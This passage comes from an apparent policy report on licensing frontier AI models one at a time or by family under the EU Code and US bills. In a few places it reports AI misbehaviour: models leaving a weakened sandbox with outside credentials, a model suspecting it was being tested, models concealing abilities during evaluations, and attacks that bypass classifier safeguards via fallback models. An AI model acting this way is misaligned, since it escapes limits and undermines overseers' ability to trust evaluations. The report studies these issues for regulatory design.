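Each unit also has too little data to expose a real fault. Suppose the regulator can rerun 200 test results, five from each unit, and a faulty scoring program has spoiled 10% of all results. In any one unit, five reruns have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled result, and a single bad result could easily be mistaken for an accident. Across all 40 units, there would be about 20 bad results, and the pattern would be obvious when they were viewed together. A fault confined to one unit is harder to detect, because only five of the 200 reruns come from that unit. Basel's desk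 tests can use 250 days of results, but Tarn might assess a model for biological weapons risk only a few times a year.

The 87% figure assumes that false alarms are independent across units. If the units share a method, false alarms tend to occur together. The chance of at least one is then lower, but if there are any, the regulator may face a dozen at once.

### What studies have found about shared errors

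Researchers have mostly studied the wrong answers that AI models give rather than errors in assessing those models, but the two are connected. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, so the grader's mistakes become errors in the assessment. Models with the same weaknesses may also fail the same badly designed test.

Models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, having the same developer raised it by about 7 points and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models also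 had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them with different architectures.

That last result is a problem for every unit of permission, because some of the error seems to be common to all strong models. Revoking one developer's permission would not correct this shared error. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal modelled on bank regulation, argues for similar reasons that reviewing individual models differs from managing risks that build up across the sector.

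Three studies found that errors were more highly correlated between models in the same family than between models in different families, though the correlations across families were also substantial. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) asked 17 models questions about images.

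| Study | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues (reading one kind of internal signal) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |

A lower correlation between two models' errors may reduce their shared mistakes only slightly. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% if their errors were independent, 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% at 0.36. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce this to 4.2%. If Tarn wants a grader for its Heron models, an accurate one may therefore be more useful than an unrelated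 one.

Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated, as the effective-number formula implies. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven families had a mean error correlation of 0.39 on a language task, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The 21 set-ups in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 independent judges.

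Correlations vary a great deal between tasks and models, so a regulator shouldn't treat any one figure as a constant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three developers' models on forecasting questions, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one cluster of models averaged 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.6 between different models' errors on three of four sets of estimation questions, and model family made no distinguishable difference.

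### How much depends on the method

Evidence about testing conditions is closer to what a regulator needs, and much of it supports a large method part. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes two faults that would have misled anyone who read only the scores. One program searched each answer for a capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as the model's choice. This helped produce a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after a repair. Another program left out the answer options, so none of four models ever chose "unknown" under any of three frameworks, and the frameworks appeared to make the models more biased. Gringras found both faults by reading the raw prompts and answers. A reviewer who checked one model at a time might well have accepted each result, because the other models' results seemed to confirm it.

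An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues estimated that, across nine benchmarks, scaffolds differed about as much as models did, although the estimate for scaffolds was very uncertain. They calculated that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because extra tasks don't average out the effect of the scaffold. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

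Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar ceiling when a single AI judge scores answers. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with a judge drawn from six current models, adding more questions could never quite raise reliability to 0.8. Asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, lifted the ceiling to 0.986. But it introduced another shared error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

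There is less evidence about the developer part. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from seven organisations after adjusting for their general ability. The effect of the organisation on safety ranks was 0.34 for one measure and 0.57 for the other, on a scale where 1 would mean that the organisation explained all the differences in rank. These effects are large, but they may reflect real differences in the models' safety, so they don't show that one developer's assessments are more wrong than another's.

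### The missing estimate for dangerous capabilities

No published study appears to have estimated these parts for assessments of dangerous capabilities. The nearest is probably a joint exercise by government AI institutes, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The institutes ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles. One model solved about 68% of the first set and 11% of the second, and the other solved 57% and 8%. Changing the puzzle set moved the result by around 50 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by at most 11 and changing the prompt by about 6. Part of the gap between the sets arose because one was harder. Two models and a single domain also can't show how much of the variation comes from the family, the developer or the domain.

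Biology has the same gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) allowed for differences between tasks and between participants, but it was one trial in one domain. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models on dangerous biology and chemistry, and found that the models' rankings by knowledge, resistance to misuse and severity of harm were only weakly to moderately related. With so few models, the study couldn't rule out chance.

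A regulator could start to collect the missing data by requiring several developers to run the same methods in the same domains, and by itself repeating a random sample of the assessments with stronger elicitation. The estimates would still be rough for years, because five developers would provide only five examples from which to estimate the part of the error due to the developer. Gringras analysed how reliably a combined safety score could distinguish five models, and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

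## Permission for a single model

Nobody has yet measured how far errors spread between assessments of dangerous capabilities, so a cautious regulator might trust each assessment only for the model the developer tested. Tarn would then need a separate permission for each of its six models, and a new decision whenever a model changed enough to make the old evidence unreliable.

### The procedure

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already describes most of the paperwork for such a permission. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they put a model on the market. If Tarn wanted to release the Heron flagship on the strength of its own assessment, a permission based on that report might work like this:

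1. **Application.** Before release, Tarn describes the model, the versions it will offer, and how they differ from its earlier models.
2. **Evidence.** Tarn submits its test results for that model, explains how it drew out the model's full ability, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would let a reviewer catch some of the scoring faults that scores alone conceal.
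3. **Decision.** The regulator checks the work and perhaps repeats some of it. If it refuses permission, the default obligations apply, so Tarn might have to wait for a government test. A refusal doesn't ban the model.
4. **Conditions.** The permission lists what Tarn must keep as it was during testing, such as the safeguards, the tools and the kinds of customer.
5. **Reassessment.** If Tarn changes any of these, or if new evidence undermines its argument, it tests again and the regulator makes a new decision.

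A Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. A regulator could turn that list into the terms of the permission. If Tarn argued that Heron posed little biological risk because it couldn't operate laboratory equipment, then connecting the model to a robotic laboratory would suspend the permission until Tarn had tested the combination.

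The Code has no approval step. A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has received an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. If the developer needed permission, it would bear the consequences of a late or thin report, because it couldn't use its own assessment until the regulator had accepted it.

### The case for judging one model at a time

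The main advantage of giving permission for a single model is that the evidence is about the model the developer releases. Tarn's security-tuned Heron model may be much better at hacking than the flagship it came from. If each model needs its own permission, Tarn has to test the security-tuned model and can't argue that the flagship's results are close enough.

Revocation is also easier to use because it affects only one model. A case from June 2026 suggests how this might look. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer in order to comply, but its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government used export-control powers because there was no permission to revoke, but its order still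 led to the withdrawal of a developer's most capable model without shutting down the rest of its business.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the suspension removed very little risk, since an attacker could have switched to another model. Revoking permission for a single model is most useful when the danger is specific to that model, and it does little about the shared errors discussed in the previous section.

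### What counts as one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed the cyber safeguards from Mythos and restricted it to vetted organisations. It also planned a version for biomedical researchers that would keep the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the latest pair, again one model with two sets of safeguards.

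At least under the Code's glossary, whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two depends on why the question is asked. A model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. When a developer compares models, however, "model" means a single version.

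This flexibility suits a duty to report because it stops a developer from describing only its safest version. But a permission needs a fixed definition of what it covers, because the regulator must know what it is revoking. The glossary also doesn't define how much a version must change to become a new model.

The two Claude products suggest a way to divide the evidence. Anthropic tested the alignment of Mythos 5 (broadly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That inference seems reasonable. Anthropic also tested Fable's safeguards, including through a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a method that broadly defeated them. But those tests don't help in judging Mythos, because its safety depends much more on who can use it.

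A regulator could therefore accept one file of evidence about the underlying model and still grant a separate permission for each version. If someone defeated Fable's safeguards, the regulator could revoke Fable's permission and let vetted users keep Mythos. If the underlying model turned out to deceive its users, the regulator should revoke both permissions.

The US government negotiated a similar arrangement. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that the commerce secretary had cleared Mythos for a small group while Fable stayed offline. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that both were due back on 1 July. For a few days, Mythos, the less protected version, was the only one anyone outside the company could use. This makes sense if the worry was that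 strangers might bypass the safeguards, because Mythos was available only to a small group of known users.

Fable also shows that a "single model" may include more than one model. If Anthropic replaced Fable's fallback model, Opus 4.8, with a more capable one, Fable's answers to risky questions would change without any change to Fable itself. A permission should therefore cover the whole configuration: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its classifiers and fallback models, its tools, and its terms of access.

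### When a change requires a new decision

The EU Code requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change that the developer plans to release, it must finish a full reassessment and update the report before releasing the change. It need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

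The developer must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. This doesn't apply if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed.

The American rules depend on how much a model has changed. California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. The federal FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature.

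That definition is partly circular, because a developer would have to know whether a change needed an assessment before it could tell whether the change was substantial. It also refers to deployment, so, read literally, it would exclude further training that made a model more dangerous but left the product otherwise the same. Elsewhere the bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification", which suggests that further training can count. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria, and it should first settle how they treat further training.

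The table applies both texts to five kinds of change. Under SB 53, the answer in every row depends mainly on the developer's own framework.

| Change | EU Code (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per task | Yes, if abilities change materially | Unclear, unless it counts as a new feature |
| New tools | Yes, if abilities change materially | Probably, as a new feature |
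| Further training | Yes, if abilities change materially | Unclear, unless the result counts as a new model |
| Weaker safeguards | Yes, if the safety argument relied on them | Probably, if the change is significant |
| Second product from the same model | Yes, if the existing argument doesn't cover it | Probably, if access or safeguards differ enough |

Computing power is the hardest of these to police, because users can increase it without the developer changing anything. Many models perform better when they can work on a problem for longer, and a customer can run a hundred copies at once. A permission could state the most computing power that the developer tested. If Tarn tested Heron for up to eight hours per hacking task and then sold a service that worked for a week, the permission wouldn't cover the new service. Speed raises a similar question, since the Code's sources of risk include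 extra computing power that speeds up a model's operations. Fable 5.2, for example, has an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster.

Changes to safeguards are easy to miss because they can leave the weights untouched. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block the same kinds of risky request as Fable 5's, except that they let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic changed the model too in that case, but a developer could loosen a classifier at any time without changing the model, and a regulator that identified models by their weights would see no difference.

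An assessment can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The Code's grounds for an update include incidents involving similar models and improvements in testing methods. Anthropic's September system card raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. If permission came up for review only after a technical change, those disclosures would not have led to a review.

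### How many decisions this would take

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, to a limited group in April 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June, and version 5.1 of both on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November. That makes four rounds of releases and seven named products in about seven months, or roughly one round every ten weeks. This count excludes Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 5, and any changes to tools or classifiers between rounds.

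At Anthropic's pace, one line of models would need about five decisions a year, or ten if each release had two versions that needed separate decisions. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code assumed that it would apply to about five to 15 companies. If each had one line and released models at that pace, a regulator would face 25 to 75 decisions a year, or 50 to 150 with two versions per release. This is a rough guide, because some companies release models less often and others have several lines. The same experts wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years, in which case permissions for single models would be impractical unless the threshold rose.

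How quickly a developer releases models matters as much as how many it releases. If a review took three months, the developer would often have a successor ready before the regulator had decided on the current model. The Code's six-month update would also rarely apply to a flagship model that was replaced after ten weeks, so most of the scrutiny would have to happen before release, when the developer is most rushed.

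Much of the work would be repetitive, since version 5.2 of a model presumably has a lot in common with version 5.1. A regulator could save time by reviewing only the differences. But it would then be relying on evidence about the older model for the newer one, which single-model permission was mainly supposed to avoid.

### Many small updates

A developer could avoid a new decision by dividing a large change into small ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that abilities can build up without triggering reassessment under either the EU Code or the state laws if the developer judges each step to be immaterial. This can also happen unintentionally, because frequent small updates are a normal way to develop software.

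Suppose Heron solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks when Tarn gets permission, and an increase of five percentage points requires a new decision. Tarn then makes ten updates that each add two points. If Tarn compares each version with the previous one, Heron reaches 60% without a new decision. If Tarn instead compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the third update requires a new decision.

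The comparison should therefore always be with the last fully assessed version. But test scores are too noisy to be the only trigger. On 200 tasks, a true success rate of 40% gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a two-point gain or see one that wasn't there. A regulator could also set limits on the total computing power used for further training since the last assessment, or on the time that has passed. The FRONTIER Act would already count later fine-tuning towards the computing total that makes a model a frontier model, so developers would need to keep most of these records anyway.

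The EU Code has an intermediate step in which developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time or training compute. They move to a fuller assessment if the results warrant it. A regulator that granted permissions could set those trigger points itself.

Strict triggers can delay repairs. If Tarn discovered that people were bypassing one of Heron's classifiers, it should be able to fix the classifier that day. The rule could let a developer tighten safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards, but require a decision before the developer loosens them.

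### Relabelling

A developer could also call a new model a minor version of an approved one. Version numbers are poor evidence of whether a model is new, since the developer chooses them and no standard defines how much has to change between 5.1 and 5.2. After a revocation, the developer could do the opposite, giving the same model a new name and applying again as if it had no history.

The remedy is to identify models by technical facts. A regulator could ask for a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does. Matching hashes would show that two products use the same weights, even if the developer gave them different names. Different hashes wouldn't show how much had changed, so the regulator would also need a record of which model each new one came from and what training the developer added. The Code requires some of this information.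 A Model Report must explain how the model differs from the developer's others on the market, and each update must include a log of changes.

Revocation should then apply to the model's weights in every product that uses them. If Tarn lost its permission for the Heron flagship because the model concealed its abilities during tests, any product that used the same weights would lose its permission too. Tarn would also have to disclose the revocation in any application for a model derived from those weights.

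### Models that the developer never releases

The most serious gap is internal use. A permission that a developer needs only before release has no effect on a model it never releases, or on any model in the months before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

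Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper describe companies that internally use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and note that internal models may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If that is right, approval before public release covers the smaller part of the risk from loss of control.

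Existing rules cover internal use less thoroughly than release. Under SB 53, large developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. Their summaries of internal risk are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so a model could be used internally for six weeks and then released between two summaries. Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act probably covers most models that a company builds into its own working systems. But for models that stay internal, they expect regulators to see mainly the developer's general framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

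The FRONTIER Act would also require quarterly summaries from large developers. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would have to examine both internal use and release, and to report at least every six months.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. To limit the number of reports, they would generally require one only for the most capable or riskiest internal model. A permission could use the same trigger. Tarn would have to run a new model to test it, so it couldn't submit full evidence before the first run. It could be free to test the model in an isolated environment, but need a provisional permission before letting the model edit the company's code or help train its successor. A second decision would come before release.

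This rule would be hard to enforce, because customers, researchers and journalists can see a public model but not an internal one. Whistleblowers can help, and California protects some employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state, but as Kwon and Casper point out, this identifies the companies and not the models they run internally. A permission system could extend registration to each internal model above a certain size. Running an unregistered model of that size would then be a violation even if no one had proved the model was dangerous, and inspectors could look for one by comparing the register with the company's records of computing use.

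## Permission for a model family

A permission for a model family would avoid much of the repetition of approving models one at a time. The developer would fully assess one member, normally the most capable, and use the results for the others. The regulator would approve the family once, then check only whether each new model belongs in it.

Tarn would need two permissions instead of six, and could also spend less time on testing. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. At 20 days each, Tarn's 30 pairs of model and domain would take 600 business days, although teams could work in parallel. Fully assessing only one Heron model and one Wren model in each domain would take 200 days. If a quick comparison for each of the other 20 pairs took two days, the total would be 240 days, or 60% less.

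Developers already save work in this way. Anthropic says in its September system card that it may skip expensive work, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that don't advance the frontier. Outside reviewers reuse evidence too. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and its knowledge of earlier models, and ran only a few tests.

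All this assumes that a weaker model is also safer. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where a model that knows less than the flagship will usually help an attacker less. It is a poor assumption for loss of control, because a less capable model could be more inclined to deceive people. It also fails if the weaker model has weaker safeguards.

The most capable member may differ between domains as well. For cyberattack, Tarn should probably assess the security-tuned Heron model, even if the flagship is better at everything else. A regulator also cannot rely on product names to identify the strongest model. Anthropic's Opus models rank below its Mythos models, but Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported.

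### Four ways to draw a family

A regulator could define a family as all the models that share a base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training. It could check this fairly easily using training records and hashes of the weights. Models with the same base tend to have similar knowledge, but later training can make them behave very differently. The definition would also exclude some closely related models. Tarn's cheaper Heron model was trained on the flagship's outputs but has its own weights, so it would fall outside the family even if it had picked up the flagship's undesirable behavior.

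A family based on the training recipe would include all models trained by the same process, whatever their base model. This makes sense for faults that arise in training, such as cheating that a scoring program accidentally rewards. But developers keep their recipes secret, and because they also change them constantly, the regulator would have to decide how much change creates a new family.

A third possibility is to define a model family by shared safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so an attack that defeats them on one model may also work on the other two. The models' capabilities still matter, because a classifier that is good enough for a weak model may not be good enough for a strong one.

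Families defined by safeguards would also have odd members. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that requests blocked by Fable 5.2 are answered by fallback models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If a regulator revoked permission for the family that contained Opus 4.8, it would also have to decide what to do about Fable.

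Finally, the regulator could ignore a model's origins and admit any model whose test results were close enough. This criterion is the closest to what the regulator cares about. But showing that two models are similar requires testing, and a developer that wants to save money will use cheap tests, which may miss the difference that matters.

Tarn might need more than one of these boundaries. It could reuse evidence about biological knowledge across models with the same base, and evidence about resistance to misuse across products with the same safeguards.

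### The EU Code's rule for similar models

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code bases similarity between models mainly on measured behaviour. It treats each risk separately, so a model can count as similar to another for biological weapons but not for cyberattack.

The developer starts with a safe reference model. A model can be a reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
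2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. Another company's model can also qualify, if the developer has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests against that reference:

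1. **Scenarios.** The developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. **Scores.** The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

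The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

The score test is only as reliable as the benchmark it uses. Anthropic recently updated a benchmark of virology questions about images. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Mythos 5 would therefore pass against Opus 5 on the old version, but on the new one it would pass only if the developer disregarded the 0.04 gap. Anthropic didn't consider these differences meaningful, which is probably right, but it means the score test can't show which of the two models is safer.

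The third test has a worse problem, because it depends on what the developer knows. A developer that runs few tests of its models' behaviour will know of few differences between them.

A model that passes is exempt from four duties:

- independent external evaluation before release
- free access for independent evaluators after release
- the six-monthly update of the Model Report, if the model passes for every risk the developer has identified
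- publication of a summary of the Model Report

A developer whose models all pass doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If the developer showed that Opus was safe and gave the other two similar safeguards, it would have "very few specific things to do" for them. The Code's text is stricter, since the developer must still identify each model's risks, evaluate the model and send the AI Office a report.

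All four exemptions reduce outside scrutiny but leave most of the developer's internal work in place. A regulator that granted permissions might prefer to let the developer skip repeated internal tests instead. It could keep a small outside check on whether the models really are similar, because the rest of the family's assessment depends on that judgement.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. At Anthropic's recent pace of a release about every ten weeks, a relative could be obsolete before anyone had fully assessed it. The Code's other duties still apply during the six months, and the developer must restrict or withdraw a model if it no longer finds the risk acceptable. But the period is the same whether the reference lost its status because a document was missing or because it had helped someone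 plan an attack. A permission could allow six months for a missing document but put the relatives under the default obligations immediately if the reference had helped plan an attack.

A developer looking for a new reference could also choose one that makes its model look safer. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 had a higher alignment risk than previous Sonnet models, but that it didn't advance the frontier set by the Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 would therefore look riskier compared with an older Sonnet than with an Opus or Mythos model. Any replacement should need the regulator's approval, and the regulator should refuse one that might share the fault that disqualified the original.

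### How small increases add up

Minor increases can add up if each model that passes by comparison becomes the reference for the next, as with small updates to a single model.

The Code doesn't clearly forbid this. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 describes a similar model as having skipped parts of that assessment, which suggests that it can't be a reference. A developer could still argue that the exemptions are part of the process, so a model that properly received them has completed it. But signatories are meant to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which favours the stricter reading. A permission should state outright whether a similar model can be a reference.

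Suppose a cyberattack takes eight steps, and a quick benchmark measures a model's success rate on a single step. The developer treats a gain of up to three percentage points as minor, and each new model scores two points higher than the last. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing the whole attack is the single-step rate raised to the eighth power.

| Model | Success at one step | Gain over previous model | Gain over original reference | Chance of completing all eight steps |
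|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 80% | – | – | 17% |
| First successor | 82% | 2 points | 2 points | 20% |
| Second successor | 84% | 2 points | 4 points | 25% |
| Third successor | 86% | 2 points | 6 points | 30% |
| Fourth successor | 88% | 2 points | 8 points | 36% |
| Fifth successor | 90% | 2 points | 10 points | 43% |

If each model becomes the reference for the next, all five successors pass, and the chance of a complete attack rises to more than two and a half times its original level. With a release every ten weeks, that rise would take about a year. If the developer has to keep using the original reference, the second successor fails and needs a full assessment.

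The example also shows that a minor increase in a score can mean a larger increase in risk. Each two-point gain raises the chance of a complete attack by about a fifth. The developer would have to decide whether that increase was material, and the Code gives no number for what counts as material.

Something a little like this has happened with Anthropic's assessments of biological and chemical risk, although the company did much more testing at each step. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for models that could replace rare experts in developing novel weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. On 1 September, it found that Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains but still fell short. Three weeks later, it wrote that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

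Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model didn't cross the threshold, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that would.

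Anthropic compares each model with a fixed threshold as well as with the last model, so this isn't strictly a chain. But the threshold is described in words, not as a number, and small steps towards it are easy to excuse. A family permission could reduce the danger by setting an advance limit on the total increase since the last full assessment.

### Models from before the Code

The most advanced models on the EU market when the Commission published the Code included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any model from that period can be a reference without a full assessment if it meets the other two conditions.

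The practical argument for the exemption is that people could already use those models, so another model that is no more dangerous adds little risk. The exemption also matters less each year because no current flagship would pass a comparison with o3, so it mainly helps small, cheap models.

Still, a model's time on the market is poor evidence about rare disasters, and better tools and prompts may make an old model more dangerous than it was in 2025. According to *Use of reference system*, a set of course notes, a new system in EU railway safety can also gain acceptance by comparison with an existing one, but only if the existing system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval. A similar rule for AI would accept o3 as a reference only if it could pass a full assessment with today's methods. Without such a rule, a chain that starts with a pre-Code model might include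 no fully assessed model.

### How alike relatives are

The safety of a family permission depends on how similar the models in the family are. Results from recent models suggest that this similarity varies a lot between risks.

Recent Claude models look fairly similar in biology. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on the updated virology test. Biology experts who had tried to extract dangerous help from both Mythos models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or below Mythos 5.

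Hacking ability is less consistent across models. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of targets in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so for only 8.8%, R&D World reported from Anthropic's figures. Both models came from Anthropic in the same spring. Mythos 5, however, was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

This may be partly because hacking ability increases in jumps. In tests on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the known flaws. But only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards exploiting them inside V8's sandbox (an isolated area that limits the damage), and escaping from the sandbox was a further jump. A quick test of whether models can trigger flaws would therefore make very different models look the same. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus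 5* that Opus 5 could find flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited far fewer of them.

A small change in version number doesn't guarantee similarity either. METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. Even two snapshots of Mythos Preview differed. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the later one completed a UK test network that no model had completed before.

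The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit this kind of increase. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. The Code's score test would easily catch an increase of that size, but a rule that admitted models because their developer had filtered the training data would miss it.

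Behaviour may be the least reliable thing to carry over from one model in a family to another. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Pogorelec. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have different names but came out within seven weeks of each other, so a family defined by training recipe might have fitted this risk better than one defined by name. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 needs some caution, because the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test.

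These figures contradict the assumption that a weaker model is safer. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed Mythos 5.2 first and then presented Mythos 5 as its weaker relative. Mythos 5 would probably have passed a comparison of ability scores, even though it left the sandbox more than 12 times as often. Only the Code's test for known differences could have excluded it, and Anthropic would have needed to run the sandbox test on both models beforehand.

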